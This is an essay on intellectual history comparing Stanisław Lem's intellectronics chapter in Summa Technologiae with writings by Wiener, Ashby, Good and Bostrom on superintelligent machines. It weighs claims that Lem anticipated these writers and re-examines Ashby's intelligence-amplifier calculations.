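# Stanisław Lem's Intellectronics and Western Arguments about Superintelligence and Control

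## Which texts are being compared, and what was each for?

Stanisław Lem's *Summa Technologiae* (1964) is a book of essays on where technology could take a civilization. Its fourth chapter is about machines that do intellectual work, including machines more intelligent than their builders. Lem called this technology intellectronics (spelled "intelectronics" in the English translation). Three scientists writing in English, Norbert Wiener, W. Ross Ashby and I. J. Good, discussed the same kind of machine in roughly the same years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a book to it, *Superintelligence*, half a century later. Lem's admirers now credit him with foreseeing much of this. An excerpt from *New Scientist* on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, lists artificial intelligence among the things he "got right, or even predicted". How far he deserves this credit depends partly on what each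 author was trying to do.

### Lem and the *Summa*

Lem (1921–2006) trained as a physician and made his name as a novelist. English-speaking readers know him best for *Solaris* (1961). His essays were less well received. In *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of Lem's theoretical books, Majewski (2018) says critics found him not literary enough and scientists found him not scientific enough.

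Lem came to the subject through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which was a risky interest in Poland in the early 1950s. A philosophical dictionary of 1955 called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience. Lem later recalled a meeting where scholarly reviewers accused him of smuggling it into *The Magellan Nebula*, his novel for teenagers, in which he had tried to disguise it as "mechaneuristics". The official position reversed after 1956. In 1957 he published *Dialogues*, his first book on cybernetics, which he said went to waste because he had written it too early.

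Lem wrote *Summa Technologiae* in 1963. The title is a pastiche of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and the scope is nearly as large. Lem aims to discuss whatever can be guessed or deduced about civilization from present knowledge, however unlikely it is to happen. Technologies interest him less for how particular devices work than for the goals they bring about, both those a society has chosen and those nobody had in mind. His extreme example is atomic energy, whose discoverers did not intend to make it possible to destroy life on Earth.

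Although it is about the future, Lem's book begins by attacking prediction. In a 1948 book, the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a founder of operational research, forecast the development of atomic weapons up to 1960 and got it badly wrong. He thought bombs would stay in the kiloton range because no target would justify a larger one. Lem blames several habits of mind for such errors. People extend existing technologies in straight lines, as nineteenth-century draftsmen did when they drew future skies full of balloons. They overlook technologies that arrive without warning, such as cybernetics. They also expect history to resolve the way a novel does. A thinker of the 1930s, told that two hostile blocs would one day each be able to annihilate the other, would have predicted either annihilation or disarmament, but by the time Lem was writing, the standoff had lasted more than fifteen years with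 neither.

Lem offers thought experiments instead of forecasts. He supposes that some goal is attainable and asks what people would have to give up to reach it. They may achieve something close to immortality, for instance, but perhaps only by losing their present bodies. Lem.pl compares the result to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. So when Lem writes that a machine is possible, he is not predicting that anyone will build it.

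In the fourth chapter, Lem promises to rely on thoroughly researched facts about the growth of science, unlike in the previous chapter, on extraterrestrial civilizations, where he admits he piled hypotheses on hypotheses. He argues that the number of scientists cannot keep multiplying as it has, so research will run out of people (he calls this the information barrier), and he brings in intelligent machines as a possible remedy. But he treats the remedies, including a machine more intelligent than its builders, as speculation. He warns that "everything we shall be talking about is pure fiction" except for the slowdown itself, which he puts thirty to seventy years away.

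The chapter then discusses the construction of an "intelligence amplifier", regulators that nobody understands, the moral decisions such regulators would make, and "electrocracy", Lem's word for the government of a society by a machine. Its later parts turn to belief and consciousness. The rest of the book covers virtual reality, a scheme for growing knowledge without any brain, human or electronic, and the redesign of the human body. Majewski treats this last theme as central and reads the *Summa* as a utopian project in which the human species takes over its own evolution, though he grants that the book is too open for any single interpretation. If he is even partly right, a comparison with Bostrom covers only one theme of the *Summa*, and probably not the one Lem cared about most.

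Joanna Zylinska's English translation, published in 2013, follows the 1974 edition, which includes changes Lem made in 1967 and 1974. The translation is therefore good evidence of what he thought by 1974, but attributing a passage to him in 1964 requires checking the first Polish edition. Zylinska also had to choose between "reason" and "intelligence" for the Polish word *rozum*, and chose "intelligence" because astrophysicists and AI researchers use it so widely. That choice is defensible, but it makes Lem sound somewhat closer to the AI literature than he may in Polish.

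### The vocabulary of cybernetics

Wiener, an American mathematician, named cybernetics in 1948 after the Greek word for a helmsman. During the war he had met regularly with engineers, biologists and doctors at Harvard. According to Majewski, they noticed that the same formulae fit certain processes in calculating machines and in nervous systems. Lem adopted four of the resulting terms and relied on them heavily.

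Feedback occurs when the result of an action influences the next action. Someone who finds the shower too hot turns the tap, feels the change, and turns it back a little. This is negative feedback, which shrinks the error. Positive feedback makes a change grow, and Lem sees it between science and technology, which speed each other up.

A regulator holds some quantity near a desired value despite disturbances. A thermostat does this for a room by switching the heating on when the temperature drops below, say, 20 degrees, and off again when the room is warm. Somebody has to set the 20-degree target, since the thermostat cannot determine it.

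A homeostat keeps the variables on which a system's survival depends within limits. The human body, for example, stays near 37 degrees in a cold street and in a hot kitchen. Lem applies the idea much more broadly. He thinks skeletons, wings and fur serve the same purpose, and so does technology, which he regards as an artificial extension of every organism's effort to master its surroundings or at least not to give in to them.

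The word also names an actual machine, the Homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ashby built in 1948 to keep four needles steady at their central positions. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. A bystander could set the conditions inside the boxes at random. If the needles then failed to settle, the machine changed its own internal conditions, trying combinations from a stock of about 300,000 random ones until the needles came to rest. Unlike a thermostat, which repeats a single response, the Homeostat tried new responses when the old one failed. Ashby (1956) stressed in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* that the designer had not foreseen in detail which combinations would work.

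A black box is a device that one knows only by what goes in and what comes out. An elevator is a black box to most passengers, who press a button and arrive at a floor. Somebody understands how the elevator works, but Lem argues that cybernetics could in theory produce devices whose structure is a mystery even to their designers. He thinks people could live with this because they already operate their bodies and brains without knowing how they work.

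In Lem's chapter, the same machine can be a regulator, a homeostat and a black box. "Regulator" refers to its job, "homeostat" to its ability to keep itself or the system it controls in balance, and "black box" to how little anyone knows about how it works inside.

### The Western texts

Wiener wrote four of the seven Western texts. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) explained the ethical and social implications of cybernetics to people who could not follow the mathematics of his first book. The chapters in the later reprint cover entropy, language, law, secrecy and the role of the intellectual, so intelligent machines are only part of the subject.

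Wiener wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a four-page article for the readers of *Science*, to take stock of cybernetics, both the technique and its effects on society, some thirteen years after his first book. Its subtitle is a warning that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers. The second edition of *Cybernetics*, the founding treatise of 1948, followed a year later with new chapters, including one on machines that learn and reproduce themselves. The book is by far the most mathematical of the four texts.

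The last text, Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), is a small book subtitled *A Comment on Certain Points where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion*. It reworks lectures he gave at Yale and material from a seminar near Paris, both in 1962. It has three themes: machines that learn, machines that make other machines in their own image, and the joint working of machines and people. Wiener discusses ethics under the third theme, and he expected his own generation to fall into some of the moral traps he describes there. His preface treats unemployment caused by automation as an existing problem, and his example of a learning machine is a program by A. L. Samuel of IBM that already played checkers and improved with experience.

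Ashby's 1956 paper is a design proposal. It appeared in *Automata Studies*, a technical volume edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, and states its main result as a theorem in set theory. TIME's *Science* pages soon presented the idea to the public, comparing it to the engine of a bulldozer. Ashby wanted a machine that could solve problems beyond the human intellect, above all social and economic ones, and he maintained that people could start building it at once. He feared that civilization had grown too complicated for its members to understand and was getting out of control. In his worked example, the users ask for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine has to find an organization that would stay stable under those conditions.

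Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person, a definition reproduced in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with the risks of AI. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good was chiefly trying to work out how to build one. Judging by its table of contents, the section on cell assemblies, groups of nerve cells that act together, takes up twenty pages, and much of the remainder concerns meaning and the retrieval of information. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four pages.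 People now quote the paper almost entirely for its argument that such machines would design still better ones.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from a worry that Good mostly set aside. Humans dominate other animals because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom asks what would happen to people if machines gained a similar advantage over them, and what people could do beforehand to avoid a catastrophe.

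| Author and text | Date | Question | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1950 | What does cybernetics mean for society? | The general public |
| Ashby, *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* | 1956 | How can a machine solve problems that defeat its designer? | Mathematicians and engineers |
| Wiener, article in *Science* | 1960 | What follows, technically and morally, once machines learn? | Scientists in all fields |
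| Wiener, *Cybernetics*, second edition | 1961 | Which laws of control do animals and machines share? | Mathematically trained scientists |
| Lem, *Summa Technologiae* | 1964 | How can a civilization go on learning? | Educated Polish readers, scientists among them |
| Wiener, *God and Golem, Inc.* | 1964 | How should people use machines that learn? | The general public |
| Good, *Speculations* | 1965 | How might one build an ultraintelligent machine, and what would follow? | Computer scientists |
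| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | How can people avoid a catastrophe? | Educated readers, philosophers and AI researchers |

The one-year gap in print between the texts of 1964 and 1965 is very weak evidence of who thought of something first. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traces his paper to talks of October 1962 and January 1963. He wrote a first draft in April 1963 and made light changes in May 1964. Wiener signed the preface of *God and Golem, Inc.* in August 1963, and Lem wrote the *Summa* in the same year. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, also finds that Good described his central idea in 1959, before he had a name for it. Lem certainly knew earlier work by Wiener and Ashby.

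### What the difference in purpose does to the comparison

Lem sees the intelligent machine as a way to keep science going when there are too few scientists. Wiener mostly writes about automation that engineers have built or soon will, and wants people to use it without giving up their own judgment. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and was essentially one of intellectual laziness. Good wants the intelligent machine built soon, while Bostrom asks how people could survive it.

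These aims affect how much one can infer from an omission. Bostrom's book would have failed at its main task without an account of how to control a superintelligent machine, whereas Lem could leave the matter out and still answer the question he set himself. But a danger that Lem mentions in passing, while making a point about the future of science, may have very little argument behind it even if it sounds just like one of Bostrom's conclusions.

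Even so, we can compare the authors directly on several questions. Can people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and how? Would such a machine design a better one, and so on? If power passed to machines, would it be because they seized it or because people handed it over? Could a machine do harm by pursuing exactly the goal its builders gave it? Once a society depended on such a machine, could anyone still stop or correct it?

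## What would make Lem a forerunner, and who had read whom?

Looking for forerunners can make loosely related ideas seem alike. Majewski reads a remark in Lem's *Dialogues* (1957) as an anticipation of the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued decades later that consciousness depends on quantum processes inside nerve cells. A character in the *Dialogues* says that living creatures and brains probably could not exist if atoms were tiny hard balls rather than the complex objects of quantum physics. This is a general point about what matter must be like before anything complicated can form from it, and one can accept it while rejecting Penrose's argument entirely. Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem, which he thinks shows that human mathematicians can do something no computer can, and then looks for the part of the brain where this might happen.

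Claims about Lem and Bostrom deserve the same suspicion. They are more plausible because Lem does write about machines more intelligent than people, but the shared subject also makes it tempting to stop checking.

### A test for anticipation

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the British historian Quentin Skinner attacked colleagues who treated old authors as if they were working toward doctrines that nobody had yet formulated. In one of his examples, the fourteenth-century political writer Marsilius of Padua made some fairly standard Aristotelian remarks about the different roles of a ruler and of the people who make the laws, and modern scholars then argued over whether he held the doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner thought the argument was pointless, because the doctrine took shape centuries after Marsilius died and he could not have meant to contribute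 to it. Skinner's general rule is that any account of what an author meant must be one the author could in principle have accepted as correct.

To apply this test to Lem, we have to restate Bostrom's idea in words Lem had available in 1964, then ask whether he would have agreed that he had said it. It proves little that Lem lacked Bostrom's vocabulary. Skinner later pointed out that Milton clearly had the concept of originality, because he boasted of attempting things no poet had tried before, although the word came into use only about a century afterwards.

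In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the American sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases of scientists independently making the same discovery, which he had examined with his colleague Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and a couple had nine. Merton concluded that science normally advances this way, because once the necessary knowledge exists, several people working on the same problem are likely to solve it. So a novelist in Kraków and a statistician in England could quite plausibly have reached similar conclusions in the early 1960s without having heard of each other, and this would be less remarkable than it sounds. Merton later coined the word "adumbrationism" for the zealous hunt for dim earlier versions of every new idea, which Lem's admirers can fall into too.

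Skinner and Merton together suggest four questions about any resemblance between Lem and another writer. Do they make the same claim? Do they support it with the same argument? Do they draw the same conclusion about what will happen, or about what people ought to do? And did Lem get there independently, or does a common source explain the match? Depending on the answers, there are four possible verdicts:

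- An anticipation is an earlier statement of the same claim, with substantially the same argument behind it and no common source from which Lem borrowed it.
- A shared source explains a resemblance when both authors drew on the same earlier work.
- A partial parallel is a resemblance in the claim but not in the argument or the conclusion, or the reverse.
- A retrospective reading is a resemblance that appears only when someone puts later concepts into the earlier text.

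The remark about atoms is a retrospective reading, or at the very best a weak partial parallel.

A resemblance can be informative even if it earns Lem no credit for priority. Majewski, for example, thinks the similarities between Lem and the posthumanists (by whom he means people who want technology to carry the human species past its biological limits) are accidental, but that both belong to the same intellectual process. That seems reasonable. If two people with different politics and aims see the same danger in a machine, this is some evidence that the danger comes from the nature of the machine and not from the writer's temperament. If they start from the same premises but disagree, one can look for the extra assumption that separates them.

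But the evidence is much weaker if both of them took the idea from Wiener, because they may have inherited the same mistake. So who had read whom matters even to a reader who doesn't care who gets credit.

### How cybernetics reached Kraków

Lem learned about cybernetics unusually early for someone in Poland. After the war, the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski ran a seminar on science for research assistants at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Polish academics were badly short of books, so Choynowski wrote to many research institutions in Canada and the United States to ask for some. Lem could not read what arrived, so he set out to learn English, according to a recollection that Majewski quotes. He started with Wiener's *Cybernetics*, working through it slowly with a dictionary, "almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs".

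This is Lem's own account, from an interview decades later, but the dates fit. *The Magellan Nebula*, the novel into which he smuggled cybernetics under another name, came out in 1955, before any translation of Wiener into Russian or Polish. The *Dialogues* draw heavily on Wiener and Ashby, and Majewski says Lem read both in English.

| Work | First edition | Selected translations |
|---|---|---|
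| Wiener, *Cybernetics* | 1948 | Russian 1958, Polish 1971 |
| Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1950 | Russian 1958, Polish 1960 |
| Ashby, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* | 1956 | Russian 1959, Polish 1961 |
| Lem, *Summa Technologiae* | 1964 | Russian 1968, German 1976, English 2013 |

Other Polish writers were more careful, perhaps because they had to be. In 1954 a philosophical quarterly printed six dialogues between a supporter of cybernetics and a Marxist critic, and by the last line the supporter calls himself an ex-follower. The logician Henryk Greniewski wrote them with two co-authors. Five years later, after the official position had changed, he published a popular introduction to cybernetics, and he later chaired the Polish Society of Cybernetics. Majewski suspects that Lem read these dialogues and that they influenced the form of his own, though certainly not the content.

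Lem otherwise kept his distance from the Polish cyberneticists. Majewski finds no references to their writings in Lem's work and hardly any mention of their names. Some of them later made sweeping claims for the field, including a cybernetic theory of personality types and a cybernetic history of Poland, so Lem may have lost little by not drawing on them. His cybernetics came mainly from abroad, which makes his sources easier to trace.

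### What Lem had already said in 1957

The *Dialogues* are eight conversations, written between 1954 and 1956, in which a thoughtful Philonous instructs an enthusiastic Hylas. Lem took both names from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. He explained very little to beginners, and few people understood the book. A reviewer in the party newspaper complained about Philonous's long rants and found the book unexciting.

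The opening conversation is about achieving immortality by copying a person's molecular structure. Philonous argues that an exact copy would not be the same person, even if the original ceased to exist the moment the copy appeared. Majewski thinks Lem may have had Wiener in mind. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had written that only technical difficulties seem to prevent us from telegraphing the pattern of a person from one place to another. Wiener was interested in whether this could be done, whereas Lem was interested in whether the person would survive it. If Lem did borrow the setup, the argument he built on it was still his own, so his sources and his arguments have to be considered separately.

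In the sixth dialogue, Philonous suggests that an artificial brain might be many times more effective than a biological one. Hylas worries that machines smarter than people will come to dominate them. Philonous regards this worry as a kind of computer fetishism, an uncritical belief that machines can do anything. At this stage, Lem himself thought progress in building artificial brains threatened society mostly by pushing people into thoughtless consumption.

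The seventh dialogue, the longest, applies the idea of feedback to whole societies. Feedback works badly when it arrives late. If hot water takes a minute to reach the shower, the person underneath will keep turning the tap, get scalded, turn it back too far, and so on. Lem thinks economies oscillate for the same reason. In a market economy, supply takes time to respond to changes in demand. Central planning, in his view, makes the delay worse, because information has to travel from the edge of the system to the center and back before anyone reacts. As more decisions move upward, the small group at the top has to deal with more information than it can handle. The usual response is to enlarge the central management, which lengthens the path further. Lem compares this to an organism that has to consciously control its heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry, and so has no time to do anything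 except stay alive.

This was daring to print in Poland in 1957, and many critics have read the rest of the book as a smokescreen for it. Majewski finds that reading too narrow. He points out that Lem would hardly have written a whole book on consciousness, evolution and machines just to hide one attack on the planned economy. The last dialogue also ends hopefully, with people using science to design a better society. Lem later thought he had put too much faith in cybernetics when he wrote the book.

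The original, very long title of the *Summa* lists *maszyny do rządzenia*, machines for governing, among the book's topics. In December 1948, a Dominican friar, Dominique Dubarle, had reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, which would run political affairs by calculating how populations were likely to behave. Wiener then discussed the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the same book that probably gave Lem the telegraphed person, so Lem quite likely met the idea of government by machine there. The matching phrase does not prove this, since anyone who had read about both computers and politics could have combined the two words. But the idea had appeared in the West at least fifteen years before the *Summa*, so Lem did not invent it, though he may have added to it.

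### Whom Lem names in the *Summa*

Lem is fairly open about his influences. He writes in the *Summa* that he believes Ashby was the first to propose the intelligence amplifier as a realistic project. Lem cites *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which ends with a few pages on amplifying intelligence, rather than Ashby's longer design paper of the same year. He may well have known the paper too, but nothing in the notes shows that he did, so it is safer not to assume that he was responding to its details.

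He also discusses Stafford Beer, a British management cyberneticist (Lem thought he was American) who proposed a steel mill that would regulate itself like a living organism. The bibliography has no entry for Beer, but it lists two papers, by Gordon Pask and Samuel Amarel, from *Principles of Self-Organization* (1962), which also includes a paper by Beer on the cybernetic factory. Lem probably read about the steel mill there, in which case he was working with research that was about a year old.

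Lem's reference to Wiener matters most. After explaining that a regulator can cause harm that nobody intended, Lem says that Wiener had precisely such consequences in mind when he devoted a chapter of the new (1961) edition of *Cybernetics* to the unpredictable results of regulators' actions. Lem therefore did not anticipate the warning, at least in its general form, because he attributes it to Wiener. Any claim to originality would have to rest on what he adds, such as a new mechanism for the harm or a different view of what people could do. Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* is missing from the bibliography, but the new chapter covers some of the same ground, so Lem could have known Wiener's view without seeing the article.

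The bibliography also includes Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing a machine's intelligence by conversation. Bostrom discusses the paper too, so it is a shared source. Lem also quotes a sceptic, Mortimer Taube, who argued in *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) that thinking machines are a myth. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were then founding artificial intelligence as a research field in the United States, are absent, as is Good.

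Comparisons with Western authors also tend to miss how much Lem drew on Soviet work. In the preface to the first edition, he credited the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky's popular book *Universe, Life, Intelligence* with a crucial role in shaping the *Summa*. The bibliography contains eight works by Soviet authors, four of them on cybernetics or information theory. Lem takes one of his examples of a regulator from a textbook by Alexey Ivakhnenko. This is a mechanical tortoise with no senses, which measures only how well it is working and wanders off whenever it is working badly.

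This leaves a gap in the test for independence. If Lem took an idea from a Soviet journal and Bostrom later thought of it himself, anyone who checked only English-language sources would credit Lem with an idea that came from a Soviet engineer. Nobody seems to have gone through Lem's Russian reading to look for such borrowings, so any claim that he anticipated a later idea has to be somewhat provisional.

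### What the dates allow

When Lem later revised the *Summa*, he also changed the chapter on intellectronics. A note near the chapter's end cites a journal issue from 1966, the year he signed the conclusion. He could in theory have revised the chapter after reading Good's 1965 paper or Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, although nothing in the notes or bibliography indicates that he did. This possibility makes it harder to claim that a particular sentence came before Good's paper, but it doesn't affect a comparison with Bostrom, who was writing forty years after Lem's last changes.

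Good had priority over Lem on his best-known idea anyway. He stated it in a lecture at IBM in 1959, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion". In 1962 he came back to the social effects of such machines in an essay for *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited himself. Both texts predate the writing of the *Summa* in 1963. (One published abstract dates the *Summa* to 1961, which would put it ahead of the essay, but the year is simply wrong.)

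This means that Lem could not have anticipated Good's central argument, even if he made the same one. At most, it would be a case of independent discovery of the kind Merton collected. Neither man seems likely to have drawn on the other's work. The IBM lecture circulated as a research report, which Lem was unlikely to see in Kraków. Good had drafted his 1965 paper by the spring of 1963, before the *Summa* was published in any language.

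Whether Lem's ideas could have reached later writers in translation depends on when they wrote and which languages they read. Soviet readers had the *Summa* from 1968 and West Germans from 1976, but the complete English version came out only a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By 2004, Frank Prengel had already put his own English translation of the opening chapter online, along with fragments of others, including the one on intellectronics. A full English translation of the *Dialogues* did not appear until 2021.

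No evidence has come to light that Good, Bostrom or Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on the *Summa*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, began writing about self-improving machines in the late 1990s, and he and Bostrom both trace the idea to Good. Bostrom did know of Lem, whom he lists in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) with Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein among the science fiction authors who explored how technology could alter the human condition. That passage refers only to Lem's fiction and doesn't mention his essays.

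People forget where they picked up an idea, so the absence of a citation is weaker evidence against influence than it looks. Lem's fiction had been available in English since the 1970s, and some of it is about very intelligent machines, so he may have had an indirect influence through the stories. By Skinner's standard, however, a claim of influence requires showing that the later author could not have found the idea in anyone else and was unlikely to have thought of it alone. Wiener, Turing and Good were all in print in English and far better known to AI researchers than anything by Lem, so it is hard to see how anybody could show this for Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

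## How could people build a machine more intelligent than themselves?

An old objection holds that people can't build a machine more intelligent than themselves. A programmer writes every instruction that a computer follows, so any cleverness in the computer must have been in the programmer first. Ada Lovelace made a similar point about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine in 1843, and a century later people still often used the argument to dismiss intelligent machines. Ashby thought it plausible enough to deserve a careful answer. Lem's intelligence amplifier faces the same objection, which he answers rather differently from Ashby.

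### Ashby's answer: intelligence as selection

Ashby asks where answers to problems come from, and declines to say what intelligence really is. He thinks intelligence tests measure one ability, picking the right response from all the possible ones. In one test for children, the tester shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, hides the dog under a cover, and asks what is there. To pass, the child must pick one word from all the possible words. Staying alive also requires selection, because an animal has to find the behavior that keeps its food and water within limits. Ashby says solving social and economic problems requires selection too.

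Producing candidates, on the other hand, is very easy. A child doodling symbols might write a true equation by accident. Ashby calculates that an equation of thirteen symbols takes 73 binary digits to encode. If we count each molecule's left and right turns after collisions as binary digits, every cubic centimeter of air encodes the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. This is no achievement, because the air encodes false equations just as readily, whereas a child who learns mathematics stops writing them. Ashby concludes that people are wrong to admire geniuses for having ideas, since the hard part is rejecting the bad ones.

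A problem-solving machine needs a random source of candidates and a device that selects among them. A critic can still object that the device will select only what its designer made it to select. Ashby compares this critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys and concludes that no machine can ever amplify a man's power. Today a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shoveling coal. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal into the furnace and when it burns, but the burning coal does far more work than he did.

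Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. Ashby measures selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green. That is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. (The example is weaker than it looks, because whoever compiled the directory had already done most of the secretary's work.)

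Ashby couples a solver, which has no list of answers to consult, to the system that people want to change, say an economy. The solver keeps disturbing the economy, drawing on a random source such as a noisy vacuum tube, and can come to rest only when the economy meets the conditions its designer has chosen. The designer has to specify what counts as success and build something that detects it, but doesn't need to know which arrangement of the economy will succeed. Ashby's Homeostat had already searched this way on a small scale, with its four needles.

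The introduction to a reprint of the paper, in a chapter called *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, summarizes Ashby's explanation, from another article, of where the extra intelligence comes from. In his view, the true designer of such a machine is the human designer together with the environment, which keeps sending the machine information while it runs. This reply seems correct. The critic is right that the machine can't get something from nothing, but wrong to assume that everything in it came from the programmer.

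The answer works only if someone can recognize success. This is easy enough when the goal is fewer than 100,000 unemployed, but much harder when it is a good scientific theory or a just constitution. In those cases, the designer might have to supply the judgment that the machine was supposed to provide.

### A thousand wheels

A random search may eventually find the answer, but it is useless if it takes longer than the age of the universe. If 1,000 wheels each have a probability of one half of coming right in any given second, and all must come right in the same second, the chance of success in that second is (1/2)^1000 and the expected wait is 2^1000 seconds.

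Now suppose that someone spins the wheels one at a time and locks each one when it comes right. Each takes two seconds on average, so the whole job takes about 2,000 seconds. If all the wheels spin together and each locks when it comes right, about 500 are still spinning after one second, about 250 after two, and about one after ten. The expected wait for the last wheel is about 11 seconds.

Ashby (1952) made this argument in the first edition of *Design for a Brain*, not in the intelligence amplifier paper. His calculation there concerns 1,000 variables in a machine searching for a stable state, and does not involve wheels. He got some of the arithmetic wrong.

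| Arrangement | Expected wait | Ashby's printed figure |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 come right in the same second | 2^1000 seconds, about 3 × 10^291 centuries | About 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another, keeping each | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| All together, keeping each | About 11 seconds | About half a second |

Ashby's formula for the second row, the number of variables divided by the probability, is correct and gives 2,000 seconds, but he seems to have multiplied by one half instead of dividing by it. The half second looks like the same slip, and his formula there also leaves out the wait for the slowest variable. These errors don't affect his conclusion, because he used the estimates only to show how far apart the times are. He illustrates the point with a crystal, which could never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at the same moment,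 but grows easily because molecules already in place stay there.

Ashby's 1956 paper has a similar calculation for a problem with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values. Trying every combination at one per second would take a number of years that is nearly 2,000 digits long. A device that tests a million combinations every microsecond would remove only about twelve of those digits. But if the solver can choose each component separately, it needs 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second.

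The crucial assumption is that one wheel can be recognized as right while the others are still wrong. This is rarely true of the parts of an economy. The best level of investment in heavy industry probably depends on wages and the coal supply, so a planner who fixed each of these separately could end up with a bad combination. Ashby knew this, but he hoped that many social and economic systems would divide, at least temporarily, into parts that hardly affect one another. He admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

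He had other reasons for hope. One can search in a model rather than in the real thing, as Leverrier and Adams did when they located Neptune with pencil and paper. Knowledge of similar problems rules out some regions in advance. And in many natural systems a small change in the settings makes only a small change in the result, so a searcher can move steadily toward better settings without trying them all. (Engineers now train neural networks in roughly this way.)

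Ashby thought chess was an unusually bad case, because moving a piece by one square can change everything. He estimated that searching two moves ahead for each side would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities per second, though he called this estimate crude. He counted as if each player moved all ten pieces at every turn. If each player moves one piece per turn, his other assumptions give about 13 million possibilities, which would take 13 seconds to search.

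Ashby opens the paper by saying that people could start building these machines immediately, but by the end he claims only that the possibility "is still open". His argument supports only the more cautious claim. He shows that a designer's intelligence does not in principle limit the machine's, but not that the search would be fast enough for the problems he cared about.

### Does an IQ of 10,000 mean anything?

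Ashby and Lem both estimate how much a machine could amplify human intelligence. Ashby says a workman commands a thousand horsepower although his own muscles provide about a tenth of one, a ratio of 10,000 to one. An amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain worker an IQ of a million. Lem uses a smaller multiplier of about 100 and arrives at an IQ of 10,000. He thinks such a device is just as possible as a machine a hundred times stronger than a person, but unlikely to be built soon, mainly because engineers were concentrating on control systems for factories.

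IQ can't be multiplied the way horsepower can, because it has no zero and no fixed unit. On modern tests, a score shows how far someone is from the average for their age. Psychologists set that average at 100 and usually count 15 points as one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Someone who scores 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be a little under 200, so there is nobody to compare the machine with.

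An older definition of IQ divides a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplies by 100. This is at least a ratio, but a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to perform like a typical thousand-year-old.

The same problem weakens Ashby's premise that the human intellect is as limited as human muscle. He bases it on a chart of adult IQ with nobody above 200. But if psychologists define the scores by rank within a population, almost nobody could reach 200, however capable human minds were. Lem makes a related mistake when he infers from IQ scores that people differ in intelligence about as little as they do in physical fitness.

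We can at least multiply Ashby's bits, but finding a number in a directory doesn't take fifteen times as much intelligence as choosing a plumber, even if it takes fifteen times as many bits. It would be better to ask which problems the machine solves, how quickly, and whether any person or team could do the same. Neither Ashby's argument nor Lem's depends on the number. We can read "an IQ of 10,000" as "far more intelligent than anyone", since Lem's later argument uses only that.

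### Lem's answer: build it without a theory

Lem states the objection as a paradox. The constructor has to build a machine "cleverer than him", but any program he prepares in advance will set the limits of the machine's intelligence. This looks as hopeless as trying to lift himself by his own hair.

Lem thinks the paradox appears only if we insist on a mathematical theory before we start building. Without that requirement, the constructor can treat the amplifier as a black box and judge it by its output. Lem admits that this may sound like theater of the absurd, so he offers some examples.

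Lem's strangest example involves ciliates, which are single-celled pond organisms. The experimenter puts powdered iron in their aquarium, and they swallow some of it with their food, so a magnetic field can influence how they swim. The changes in the field are the inputs and the ciliates' behavior is the output. This makes the aquarium a crude controllable system, even though the experimenter could not draw a diagram of a single ciliate. Lem insists that somebody had actually done this. He was probably thinking of Stafford Beer, who fed iron filings to water fleas and tried to steer them with magnets. Lem also mentions passing electric current through solutions so that substances settle out and change the conductivity, which resembles Gordon Pask's experiments with metal threads.

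The ciliates show that people can assemble a controllable system from parts they don't understand, but not that this method would produce anything intelligent. Lem himself acknowledges that these trials had produced no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disliked the approach.

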